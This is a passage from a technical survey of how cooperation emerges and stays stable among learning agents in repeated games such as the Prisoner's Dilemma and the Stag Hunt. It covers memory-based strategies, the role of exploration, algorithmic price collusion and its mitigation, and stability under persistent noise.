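The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future payoffs count. A payoff one round away counts $\gamma$ times as much as the same payoff now, and a payoff two rounds away counts $\gamma^2$ times as much. Equivalently, $\gamma$ is the probability that the game continues after each round.

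### How memory changes the payoffs

Suppose the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever. An agent that always cooperates gets $b - c = 4$ in every round, worth $4/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that defects gets $b = 5$ once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{4}{1-\gamma} \ge 5, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \ge \frac15 .$$

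For other payoffs the threshold is $c/b$.

To see what this does to learning, treat a whole policy as a single choice. Each agent decides at the start of a repeated game whether to play grim trigger or always defect. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its average payoff per round is:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 4 | −0.1 |
| Always defect | 0.5 | 0 |

This is a Stag Hunt. Joint grim trigger is now a strict equilibrium, so the results for games without memory apply to it. If both agents play grim trigger with the same probability $p$, the replicator equation returns them to full cooperation from every $p$ above $(1-\gamma)/(4\gamma)$, and $-\ln p$ is again a Lyapunov function. This threshold is 2.8% at $\gamma = 0.9$, 25% at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 58% at $\gamma = 0.3$. It reaches 100% at $\gamma = 0.2$, where the basin vanishes.

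These figures overstate how stable cooperation is, because they assume agents choose between only two policies. An agent that remembers one round has many more to choose from, and some of them make cooperation less stable.

### After a single mistake

Two agents have been cooperating when one defects by accident. Tit-for-tat copies the other agent's last move. Win-stay lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects if they did different things. The table shows what two copies of each policy do next. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the move of the agent that made the mistake is listed first.

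| Policy | Next three rounds | Long-run payoff | Best reply to itself after every history if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CD, DC, CD | 2 | $\gamma = 0.2$ exactly |
| Win-stay lose-shift | DD, CC, CC | 4 | $\gamma > 0.25$ |
| Grim trigger | DD, DD, DD | 0 | $\gamma > 0.2$ |

The last column comes from *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021). Two agents take turns learning the best one-round-memory policy against the other's current one. Usui and Ueda checked all sixteen deterministic policies of this kind and found that, outside special cases, three are optimal against themselves: grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and always defecting, which qualifies at every $\gamma$.

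Tit-for-tat fails because it prescribes that the agents retaliate in turn after a mistake. Either agent could end this by cooperating once when tit-for-tat prescribes defection. That agent would then receive 4 in every round from then on, instead of alternating between 5 and −1, which is better for any $\gamma$ above 0.2. Without mistakes, the retaliation never starts, and joint tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.2.

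Win-stay lose-shift recovers in two rounds but needs more patient agents, because its punishment lasts only one round. A defector gets 5 and then 0, while a cooperator gets 4 and then 4, so cooperating is better only if $4 + 4\gamma > 5$. Against a partner that always defects, win-stay lose-shift cooperates every other round and loses 1 each time.

### Responses that nobody uses

When two grim-trigger agents cooperate, neither ever punishes the other. An agent that cooperates unconditionally would earn the same 4 per round against either of them. Learning from payoffs therefore doesn't favor either policy, and if something nudges an agent from one towards the other, learning doesn't move it back. This is the main obstacle to proving that memory-based cooperation is stable.

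It matters because the unused punishment is what makes defection unprofitable. Take $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose the agents always cooperate with probability $u$ and play grim trigger otherwise. Everyone earns 4 for every $u$. A newcomer that always defects would earn

$$5u + 0.5(1-u),$$

which exceeds 4 once $u$ is above 7/9. So the probability of grim trigger can drift from 100% down to 22% without any visible change in behaviour, and below that the first defector prospers.

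What happens then is less bleak than it sounds. Defectors exploit unconditional cooperators in every round but grim trigger only once, so an outbreak of defection raises the ratio of grim trigger to unconditional cooperation. For two agents that share one policy, the replicator equation for these three policies has an exact solution. Let $r$ be the probability of always cooperating divided by that of grim trigger. The quantity

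$$(35 - r)\,r^{1/9}$$

has the same value just before an outbreak and just after it. If drift has left grim trigger at 10%, then $r = 9$, and a trace of defection grows until the agents defect unconditionally 43% of the time. It then dies out, leaving grim trigger at 57%. If grim trigger has fallen below 2.8%, defection takes over for good.

Cooperation also erodes in models of evolving populations. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, 100 individuals choose among simple policies and make mistakes 1% of the time. The population tends to move from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to always cooperating, and then back to always defecting, which is the most common policy in the long run.

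How fast agents lose their tendency to retaliate depends on how they store it. A Q-learner with a table updates only the entry for its current situation, so its estimates for unused situations don't change until exploration leads it to them. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so training on cooperative rounds can change how the agent would respond to a defection.

### Returning to a set of policies

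If nothing distinguishes the policies on a line from one another, we can ask whether the agents return to the line, since requiring them to return to one particular point on it is too strict. The definitions of Lyapunov and asymptotic stability still apply if we measure the distance to a set $M$, here the line, instead of to a single point. The Lyapunov function must then be zero on all of $M$ and positive at nearby points outside it.

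In the example with three policies, the natural choice for $V$ is the probability $d$ of always defecting, which is zero wherever the agents fully cooperate. When $d$ is small,

$$\dot d \approx -(3.5 - 4.5u)\,d ,$$

where $u$ is the share of unconditional cooperation among the cooperative policies. $V$ therefore falls near every mixture with $u$ below 7/9, and agents that start close to such a mixture return to full cooperation.

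Yet the line as a whole is unstable, because it includes the mixtures with $u$ above 7/9. Shortening the line doesn't make it asymptotically stable either. For example, if we keep only the part with $u \le 0.7$, agents that start at $u = 0.701$ without defecting stay there, just outside the set. We can prove only that after a small enough push the agents cooperate again, possibly with a different $u$.

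This leaves open what happens after the next disturbance. Ten disturbances may each be harmless alone but together carry $u$ past 7/9, even though an observer checking after each one would see cooperation fully restored. To rule this out, we would need something that brings $u$ back down, such as occasional defections that make retaliation worthwhile.

### A folk theorem for learning

Patient players can sustain almost any outcome of a repeated game by threatening to punish deviations. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because they were widely known before anyone published a proof. Folk theorems identify which equilibria exist, and *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) examines which of them learning agents can reach.

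The model allows any finite number of agents and actions. The agents play a repeated game that ends with a small probability after each round, update their policies, and play again. Each agent can condition its actions only on a fixed number of recent rounds, called its recall. A policy is a probability distribution over deterministic rules, as in the grim-trigger table above. The learning dynamics belong to a family that includes the replicator equation and projected gradient ascent.

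The usual definition of a strict equilibrium doesn't work here, because an agent can change its response to a history that never occurs without affecting its payoff. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore call two joint policies equivalent if the same histories can occur under both and the agents act identically after each of them. A joint policy is a strict equilibrium with finite recall if every policy change one agent can make within its recall either lowers that agent's payoff or leads to an equivalent joint policy. Joint grim trigger is strict by this definition for $\gamma$ above 0.2.

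Near such an equilibrium, the argument for strict equilibria without memory still works for every change that affects behaviour. Any rule that acts differently in a situation that occurs earns less by some margin, so its probability shrinks. If agents start close enough, their behaviour converges, though their policies may end up anywhere nearby in the set of equivalent ones, just as $u$ did.

The members of that set can differ greatly in how well they resist defection. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues point out that some aren't even Nash equilibria, using mutual defection as an example. If one agent switches to "defect first, then play tit-for-tat" while its partner always defects, both still defect in every round. But the partner could now do better by cooperating, earning 3.5 per round instead of 0 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Responses that are never triggered can therefore undermine defection as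 well as cooperation.

The folk theorem concerns payoffs. A list of payoffs is feasible if the agents can achieve it on average, and individually rational if each agent gets at least what it could secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. If agents can observe one another's actions and are as patient as folk theorems require, every feasible and individually rational list of payoffs can be achieved by a joint policy that has a basin of attraction. That basin has positive volume, so agents that start at random have some chance of starting inside it.

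In our Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 0. Full cooperation gives each agent 4, which is more than 0, so it has a basin of attraction. The same is true if one agent always cooperates and the other cooperates in two rounds out of five, which gives them average payoffs of 1 and 4.6. Mutual defection also has a basin. The theorem shows that learning can lead to cooperation, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation over the alternatives.

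That would require knowing the sizes of the basins, which Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open. The two-policy game shows how much these sizes can vary. Joint grim trigger is a strict equilibrium at both $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.21$, but the agents return to it from $p = 0.03$ when $\gamma = 0.9$ and only from above $p = 0.94$ when $\gamma = 0.21$. The number of possible rules also grows quickly with memory. An agent with two actions and one round of recall has 32 deterministic rules, counting its choice in the first round, and with two rounds of recall it has about two million.

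### Can Q-learners reach cooperation from defection?

For one algorithm, we know some starting points that lead to cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) study two Q-learners that remember the previous round and share a single table of value estimates. They prove that learners that begin by always defecting can end up playing win-stay lose-shift if some of the initial estimates are optimistic.

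It is easiest to follow with numbers. Take our payoffs, $\gamma = 0.6$, no exploration, and these initial estimates:

| Previous round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 2 | 3 |
| Both cooperated | 6 | 8 |

The agents defect, receive 0, and lower the 3. Once it drops below 2, both agents cooperate after mutual defection. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating and defecting. This pulls the 8 down towards 3.75, the true value of defecting in that pattern. Once it falls below 6, the agents also cooperate after mutual cooperation, and the 6 climbs towards 10, the value of cooperating forever. With a step size of 0.1, they defect for ten rounds, alternate for eight, and cooperate from then on.

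Bertrand and colleagues prove that when the agents explore a little, a small enough step size gives the same outcome with high probability. However, "cooperative" in that theorem also covers the alternating policy, which earns an average of 2 instead of 4. In their simulations, cooperation was common when the step size and exploration rate were small and disappeared when the agents explored 20% of the time. They also trained a small neural network, first against a random partner and then against itself, and it reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations.

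This result depends largely on the agents sharing a table. When one agent switches to cooperation, its copy switches in the same round, so without exploration neither ever cooperates alone. With separate tables, the first agent to try cooperating would get −1 and might well stop. Bertrand and colleagues acknowledge that their proof depends on the shared table. They cite simulations without it in which the agents keep changing policies but play win-stay lose-shift most of the time.

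Whether agents return to cooperation depends more on their initial value estimates than on their initial policy. Some agents defect because they have accurately learned what defection leads to. They estimate the value of cooperating after mutual defection at −1, so they keep defecting. Two pairs of agents can therefore both always defect while only one pair is in the basin of cooperation. Whether agents recover from a collapse depends on whether they also learned from it that cooperation fails.

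### How large an invasion can cooperation withstand?

Biologists and political scientists have studied the same problem in populations, where new policies arrive by mutation. In 1987 Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable when the future matters enough. Their argument uses two mutants at once, the first of which lets the second invade.

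García and van Veelen (2016) show in *In and out of equilibrium I* that if a repeated game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium can be invaded in two steps. A first mutant does as well as the existing strategy, so it can spread by drift, and its presence gives a second mutant an advantage. For example, players who always cooperate can drift into a population playing grim trigger, and players who always defect can then exploit them. The paper calls these routes stepping-stone paths and shows that they also lead out of defection.

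Making equally good policies rare is not enough to make cooperation stable. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014) considers policies with one round of memory that always leave some chance of either action, so that every response gets used. Other policies can still invade all of these except a special class called equalizers. Breaking ties by penalizing complexity, as van Veelen and Garcia (2012) do in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, does not help either. An agent is then penalized for having a punishment that it never uses, so the simpler policy of always cooperating does slightly better than grim trigger, and retaliation erodes faster.

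These results set a demanding standard, since cooperation fails it if there is even one successful route away from it. In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak proposed measuring how stable a strategy is by its minimal stabilising frequency, the smallest share of the population it needs to resist any group of invaders. The lower this frequency, the larger the invasion the strategy can withstand.

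A dangerous invader for grim trigger is one that recognises its own kind. It defects in the first round as a signal, then cooperates with partners that did the same and defects against everyone else. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it earns 3.6 against itself and 0.5 against grim trigger. If grim trigger has share $p$, it does better than the invader when

$$4p - 0.1(1-p) > 0.5p + 3.6(1-p),$$

or $p$ above 51%. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the figure approaches one half, and no strategy can manage with less. Always defecting, by contrast, needs more than 97% at $\gamma = 0.9$ just to hold off grim trigger. Bendor and Swistak prove that this ranking is general: conditional cooperators that retaliate need the smallest share, and pure defectors the largest.

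Their measure is consistent with the stepping-stone results, because a population of retaliators can resist a large invasion and still gradually lose its retaliators to a policy that does equally well. For learning agents, the measure corresponds to the size of a single push and doesn't cover drift between pushes.

In some models, the outcome is a group or cycle of policies rather than a single stable policy. In the simulations of *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014), the winners were groups of policies that mutate into and support one another. *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) finds stable cycles in which cooperation repeatedly returns after a period of defection but never lasts.

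### When the cooperators are sellers

When two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high, a stable cooperative equilibrium is bad for their customers. Undercutting is defection in this setting, and a price war is the punishment. In an experiment, Calvano and colleagues forced a trained pricing algorithm to cut its price. Its rival retaliated, and then both raised their prices again.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, use "collusion" only for cases in which agents sustain higher payoffs through the threat of punishment and leave a third party worse off than under competition. In their baseline simulation, two Q-learners choose among 15 prices. They settle at about 1.82, compared with a competitive price of 1.47, and capture 88% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. Bertrand and colleagues cite a real-world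 study of German petrol stations, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where several competitors used them.

Drift in unused responses suggests a way to weaken such a cartel: get rid of the retaliation and undercutting will pay. Sivachandran and Paleja do this on purpose. Their method, CURB, compares how a seller sets prices after its rival has undercut with how it sets them otherwise. The difference between the two distributions,

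$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12 \sum_a \big|\,\pi(a \mid \text{rival undercut}) - \pi(a \mid \text{rival did not})\,\big| ,$$

is 0 if the seller ignores what its rival did and 1 if its responses never overlap. CURB subtracts $\lambda$ times this number from the seller's reward while it learns. For two sellers and a large enough $\lambda$, they prove that no equilibrium of the punishing kind survives.

The proof doesn't guarantee competitive prices, since the sellers might each charge the monopoly price regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also periodically feeds each learner invented experiences of undercutting without being punished. In the simulations, the penalty alone reduced collusion somewhat and the invented experiences alone barely did, but together, with $\lambda = 0.2$, they cut the sellers' share of the cartel profit from 88% to 0.3%. With three sellers, the method needed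 $\lambda = 0.5$. It also worked when sellers chose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between neural networks.

The proof requires $\lambda$ to be at least as large as the gap between a seller's best and worst payoffs. That gap is about 1 or more in these simulations, which count the monopoly profit as 1. The successful runs used much smaller penalties together with the invented experiences, for which there is no theorem, so the evidence that CURB works at those settings is purely experimental.

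It also has to be part of the sellers' own algorithms, and a seller that profits from collusion has little reason to install it. It targets only collusion that depends on punishment, but algorithms with no memory can sometimes keep prices high too.

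## How does exploration change the stability of cooperation?

Learning algorithms usually explore through either an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its policy random, or an ε-greedy rule, which makes the agent pick a random action a fixed fraction of the time. Both cause random errors, which matter over the long run. Exploration also changes the average direction of learning, and this change alone can move, stabilise or remove a rest point.

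### A pull towards random play

Entropy measures how random a policy is. For an agent that cooperates with probability $x$ it is

$$H(x) = -x\ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x),$$

which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest at $x = \tfrac12$. With an entropy bonus, the agent learns to maximise its payoff plus $\eta H$, where $\eta$ is the exploration strength.

Let $z = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ be the log ratio of the two action probabilities, and let $D$ be the value of cooperating minus the value of defecting. The slope of $H$ is $-z$, so the bonus changes the advantage of cooperating from $D$ to $D - \eta z$. The replicator equation becomes $\dot x = x(1-x)(D - \eta z)$, and since $\dot z = \dot x/(x(1-x))$,

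$$\dot z = D(z) - \eta z .$$

The term $-\eta z$ pulls the agent back towards choosing both actions equally often, and the pull grows with the strength of the agent's preference. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives the same equation, up to the unit of time, for Q-learners that pick each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/T}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value. The temperature $T$ plays the role of $\eta$.

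This bonus is applied anew at every moment, unlike the entropy penalty of agents that add up their payoffs. Those agents weigh the penalty against a total score that keeps growing, so the penalty matters less and less.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, $D = -1$ whatever the partner does. The only rest point with both actions in use is $z^* = -1/\eta$. Take $V = \tfrac12(z - z^*)^2$. Then

$$\dot V = (z - z^*)(-1 - \eta z) = -\eta(z-z^*)^2 = -2\eta V .$$

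$V$ also grows without limit as $z$ goes to plus or minus infinity, so the agents return to $z^*$ from every start that gives both actions some probability. Their distance from $z^*$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta t}$, which makes the stability global and exponential. But at $z^*$ the agents mostly defect. When $\eta = 0.5$, the rest point is $z^* = -2$, where they cooperate only 12% of the time. When $\eta = 1$, they cooperate 27% of the time, and no value of $\eta$ raises this to one half.

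### Why mixed equilibria need exploration

Two agents that follow the plain replicator equation circle the equilibrium of Matching Pennies forever. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* generalises this to stochastic games, in which the agents' actions also change the state of their environment. The agents use actor–critic learning, so each has a policy (the actor) and estimates of how much each action is worth in the long run (the critic). The analysis assumes that the critic adapts much faster than the actor, so $D$ is the true difference in long-run value under the current joint policy.

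Take any region of joint policies, measured in log ratios, and follow all its points as the agents learn. Without exploration the region may stretch and fold, but its weighted volume never changes. The weight is

$$w = \det(I - \gamma T),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between environmental states. With $K$ states, $w$ lies between $(1-\gamma)^K$ and $(1+\gamma)^K$. For two states and $\gamma = 0.9$ these bounds are 0.01 and 3.61, so no region can shrink to less than 1/361 of its original volume. If a fully mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable, a small region around it would have to shrink to nothing. No such equilibrium can therefore be asymptotically stable. Pure policies such as joint stag can still attract, because a probability of zero or one lies infinitely far away in log ratios.

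With exploration, the pull $-\eta z$ shrinks every coordinate at the rate $\eta$, and volume is no longer conserved. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $D$ with respect to $z$ at a mixed rest point, which measures how strongly a change in the policies feeds back into the values. The rest point is exponentially stable if and only if

$$\max_k \operatorname{Re}\lambda_k(J) < \eta ,$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $J$. For the one-shot games this gives:

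| Game | Eigenvalues of $J$ | Stable when |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0, 0 | $\eta > 0$ |
| Matching Pennies | $i$, $-i$ | $\eta > 0$ |
| Stag Hunt, both hunting stag with probability $x$ | $\pm 10x(1-x)$ | $\eta > 10x(1-x)$ |

In Matching Pennies, any exploration turns the loops around the equilibrium into inward spirals. It can also stop the outward spiral that exponential weights with a fixed step produces. With a step of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks once the exploration rate $\eta$ is just above 0.05.

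The paper tests the theory in a version of Matching Pennies with two states. Agent 1 wins if the coins match in one state and if they differ in the other, and the state switches whenever agent 1 shows heads. Without exploration ($\eta = 0$), agents that ignore the future cycle in closed loops. At a discount factor of 0.95 their learning is chaotic, and changing the initial probabilities by 0.001 eventually leads to quite different paths. The usual measure of chaos is the maximum Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate. It is related to Lyapunov functions only by name. The exponent is positive for large discount factors when $\eta = 0$, but negative for every discount factor tested when $\eta = 0.1$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.95, paths from ten random starts all converged to the equilibrium at which both agents show heads half the time.

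### A Prisoner's Dilemma that defection can ruin

None of this favours cooperation unless cooperating benefits the agent that does it. In the paper's other experiment, the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 5$ and $c = 1$ in a prosperous environment that degrades if either agent defects. Both agents then earn nothing until the environment recovers, which happens with probability 0.05 per round. The discount factor is 0.9.

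With weak exploration, $\eta = 0.5$, the agents reach the cooperative equilibrium when they start from about half of all joint policies, and they end up mostly defecting when they start from the others. At $\eta = 1.5$, they reach cooperation from every joint policy that gives both actions some probability. At $\eta = 3$ and $\eta = 5.5$, exploration also weakens strong preferences for cooperation, and the agents cooperate less.

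We can see why by working out $D$. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability $x$ while the environment is prosperous, and let $V_A$ be the long-run value of being in that state. Being in the degraded state is then worth $0.31V_A$. An agent that defects saves 1 now, but turns a chance $x$ of staying prosperous into certain degradation, so

$$D = -1 + 0.62\,x\,V_A, \qquad V_A = \frac{4x}{0.72 - 0.62x^2}.$$

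$D$ is negative for small $x$, where the environment will collapse anyway, and positive once $x$ exceeds 0.48. Exploration pulls the agents towards $x = 0.5$, just above this threshold. If the pull is strong enough, it therefore moves defectors to where cooperating has the higher payoff, and the payoffs then move them further towards cooperation.

Solving $D = \eta z$ gives the stable rest points at the four exploration strengths:

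| $\eta$ | How often the agents cooperate at stable rest points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13%, or almost always |
| 1.5 | almost always |
| 3 | 52%, or almost always |
| 5.5 | 51% |

The defecting rest point disappears when $\eta$ reaches about 0.89. A new rest point, where the agents choose almost at random, appears at about 1.96 and is the only one above 4.66. Between 0.89 and 1.96, agents return to cooperation after any collapse, but slowly. At $\eta = 1.5$, cooperation takes about ten units of time to climb from 13% to 80%, mostly because $D$ and the pull nearly cancel when the agents choose at random.

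Exploration removes defection only when the threshold for cooperation is below one half. With a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, cooperation has the higher payoff only when $x$ exceeds 0.64. Random play falls below this threshold, so a stable rest point with less than 50% cooperation survives at every exploration strength. For these payoffs, the discount factor must be above about 0.83 for exploration to remove defection.

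Something similar seems to happen with neural networks. *MAPPO-LCR* (2025) trains agents in a spatial public goods game, which multiplies the agents' contributions by a factor $r$ and shares out the result. The agents start with defectors in one region and cooperators in the other. For $r$ below 5, cooperation emerged only when the weight on the entropy bonus exceeded 0.01, and a larger bonus made it emerge at still lower $r$. For $r$ above 5, where cooperation would have taken over anyway, a large bonus slowed the approach to full cooperation. The paper attributes the emergence of cooperation to random cooperative acts early in training, which give the critic examples to learn from. This mechanism differs from the pull on preferences, and the experiment does not separate the two.

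### Sudden jumps

In the Stag Hunt the threshold is 0.7, so random play lies on the wrong side and exploration endangers cooperation. If both agents hunt stag with probability $x$, the rest points satisfy

$$10x - 7 = \eta\ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

For small $\eta$ there are three rest points, close to joint stag, joint hare and the mixed equilibrium. As $\eta$ grows, the cooperative point and the unstable one near the mixed equilibrium approach each other, and at $\eta \approx 0.91$ they merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation. Just before this happens, the agents still hunt stag 90% of the time. Just afterwards, only the rest point near joint hare remains, and there they hunt stag about once in two thousand rounds.

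An ε-greedy Q-learner in the same game keeps playing stag with its partner until the partner's reliability falls to 70%. With an entropy bonus, joint stag disappears before reliability falls that far, because the bonus makes agents respond to each other's randomness. When one agent becomes less reliable, stag loses some of its advantage for the other, which then explores more and becomes less reliable itself.

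Once the agents have settled on joint hare, lowering exploration does not restore cooperation, since joint hare is stable at every lower $\eta$. The length of a disturbance therefore matters as much as its size. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.5, where the agents hunt stag 99.7% of the time, and someone raises it to 1. The agents recover if $\eta$ returns to 0.5 within about nine units of time, because they are still inside the basin of cooperation. After that, they end up hunting hare permanently, even if $\eta$ returns to 0.5.

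In *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) prove general results about such jumps. In a two-action game where both agents prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by even one of them leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, and they stay there after exploration stops. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner that picks at random. In their Stag Hunt simulation, a temporary rise in exploration permanently moved the agents from hunting stag together to the safe outcome.

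The same mechanism can restore cooperation if stag is the risk-dominant choice, as in Kianercy and Galstyan's version of the game, where the threshold is 0.4. As exploration grows, the joint-hare equilibrium disappears at $\eta \approx 0.73$, and agents stuck there move to hunting stag about 98% of the time. A temporary increase in exploration would then restore cooperation after a collapse. Leonardos and Piliouras show that exploration can produce arbitrarily large gains or losses, depending on the game.

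When the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, as in the Battle of the Sexes, the outcome depends on when and how strongly each agent explores. Unequal exploration can create rest points that don't correspond to any Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan find such points in games with a single Nash equilibrium, and the points vanish when both agents' exploration rates are low enough.

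Stability can disappear like this even though a Lyapunov function exists at every fixed exploration strength. Leonardos and Piliouras construct one for potential games, in which a single function, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its action. For the Stag Hunt with stag probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is

$$V = -(10pq - 7p - 7q) - \eta\big(H(p) + H(q)\big).$$

$V$ falls along every path until the agents reach a rest point, and the stable rest points are the local minima of $V$. $V$ depends on the exploration setting $\eta$. As $\eta$ grows, the minimum near joint stag becomes shallower, and it disappears at $\eta = 0.91$. A stability proof for one exploration setting is therefore of little use for an algorithm that changes its exploration during training, as many do.

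### Enough exploration to make the start irrelevant

If exploration is strong enough, the starting point stops mattering in any game. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, prove that $N$ agents converge to a unique equilibrium from everywhere if each one's exploration strength exceeds

$$\delta(N-1),$$

where $\delta$ is the most that one agent can change another's payoff for a given action by switching its own. The Lyapunov function is again the KL divergence from the equilibrium. *DICE* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of language-model agents. It proves that there is a single equilibrium, with fast convergence to it, when the entropy bonus outweighs a measure of how strongly the agents' incentives depend on one another.

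The exploration needed for these guarantees can lower payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, a partner's choice moves the payoff for stag between 5 and −5, so $\delta = 10$ and the theorem requires $\eta > 10$, although the true threshold for uniqueness is 0.91. At $\eta = 10$ the agents hunt stag 43% of the time and earn 0.85 each on average, less than the 2 they would get by always hunting hare. Hussain and colleagues also found games in which total payoffs fell as exploration pushed the agents towards equilibrium, and they give a condition under which agents that never converge do better than agents at equilibrium.

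The bound also grows with the number of agents, which would make large groups hard to stabilise. Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, find that the exploration needed for stability in competitive games with random payoffs depends on how many neighbours each agent interacts with, not on the total number of agents. Large groups can therefore avoid the problem if each agent has only a few neighbours. The theory is exact only when each agent has a very large number of actions, but simulations of smaller games agreed with it.

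### When rare exploration protects cooperation

For ε-greedy Q-learners in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* comes to what looks like the opposite conclusion. When exploration is rare, the agents can settle into a stable pattern of mostly cooperating. When it is frequent, only defection is stable. The cooperative pattern exists if

$$\varepsilon < 1 - \sqrt{c/b},$$

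which is about 0.55 for $b = 5$ and $c = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the agents in this pattern cooperate 94% of the time, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ they cooperate 62% of the time. Mutual defection is stable too, so the agents reach cooperation only if their initial value estimates are optimistic enough.

Cooperation can last in this game when agents rarely explore, even though defecting always gives a higher payoff. While both agents cooperate, they seldom try defecting, so their estimate of its value rises slowly. Eventually it exceeds their estimate for cooperating, and both switch to defection. They then defect in nearly every round, quickly learn that mutual defection gives a low payoff, and switch back before their estimate for cooperating has changed much. On average the two estimates stay equal, and the agents cooperate most of the time. If they explored more, they would update both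 estimates at similar rates and learn that defection gives a higher payoff.

The pattern thus depends on each agent updating its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. Suppose instead that the agents updated both estimates equally fast. The gap $h$ between the estimates for cooperating and defecting would then follow

$$\dot h = -\alpha(h + 1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, because expected future payoffs enter both estimates equally and cancel. With $V = \tfrac12(h+1)^2$, every start leads to $h = -1$, and so to defection, for every $\varepsilon$. Collecting many rounds into each update has nearly this effect. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a batch of 64 rounds contains the less common action 96% of the time, and the cooperative pattern disappears.

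The entropy equation makes the same assumption. Kianercy and Galstyan assume that every action's estimate follows its average payoff at the same speed, and the actor–critic analysis assumes that the critic's estimates fully converge before the policy changes. In those models exploration affects only preferences. In the ε-greedy model it also affects how quickly agents learn the payoffs of actions they rarely take, so when exploration is rare, they keep a mistaken estimate that helps sustain cooperation.

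A second difference is that cooperation in the degradable environment is the better choice once the partner cooperates often enough, so agents with accurate estimates can sustain it. In the one-shot game, agents can sustain cooperation only if their estimates are inaccurate. The proof of the cooperative pattern in that game also assumes that both agents start with identical estimates, so that they switch their preferred action at the same time.

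When cooperation is worthwhile, the two kinds of exploration behave more alike. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also studies ε-greedy agents in a game with two states, where mutual cooperation is worth more in the future because it leads to the state with the higher benefit, $b_A$ instead of $b_B$. Always defecting is stable as long as

$$\gamma\varepsilon^2(b_A - b_B) < 4c .$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, both agents play at random, and the defecting equilibrium remains if defection yields a higher return than cooperation against a random partner. Defection does yield more for $b_A = 5$, $b_B = 2$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so no amount of exploration removes the defecting equilibrium, as in the degradable environment with impatient agents.

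In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the effect of exploration on stability depends on the cooperative strategy. For ε-greedy agents with one round of memory, $b = 5$, $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the paper's conditions make win-stay lose-shift stable up to $\varepsilon \approx 0.42$. Grim trigger loses its stability at 0.09 and regains it at 0.51. After mutual defection, exploration sometimes makes the partner cooperate by accident. A patient agent does better by cooperating until this happens, but grim trigger keeps defecting. Win-stay lose-shift already cooperates after mutual defection, so the agent can't gain by deviating in this way.

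Exploration also counters the drift in unused punishments, because agents following an $\varepsilon$-greedy rule keep encountering every situation. Where win-stay lose-shift is stable, the complete policy is therefore stable, including the responses that cooperating agents seldom use. With small $\varepsilon$, however, the agents correct those responses only slowly.

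## What becomes of cooperation when the perturbations never stop?

Asymptotic stability guarantees that agents return after one small push if nothing else disturbs them on the way back, but persistent noise keeps disturbing them. Suppose that from any point in the basin of a cooperative equilibrium, the agents have at least a chance $a > 0$ of enough bad luck in the next 100 rounds to carry them out. The chance that they stay in the basin for $n$ such stretches is then at most $(1-a)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the agents eventually leave however small $a$ is. We can't infer from asymptotic stability alone how long this takes.

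### Two weaker guarantees

If the disturbance has a maximum size, we can still ask how far it can hold the agents from equilibrium. Write the system as $\dot x = f(x,u)$, where $u(t)$ is the disturbance. Input-to-state stability, which the control theorist Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, requires that

$$\|x(t)-x^*\| \;\le\; h\big(\|x(0)-x^*\|,\,t\big) + g\big(\sup_s \|u(s)\|\big).$$

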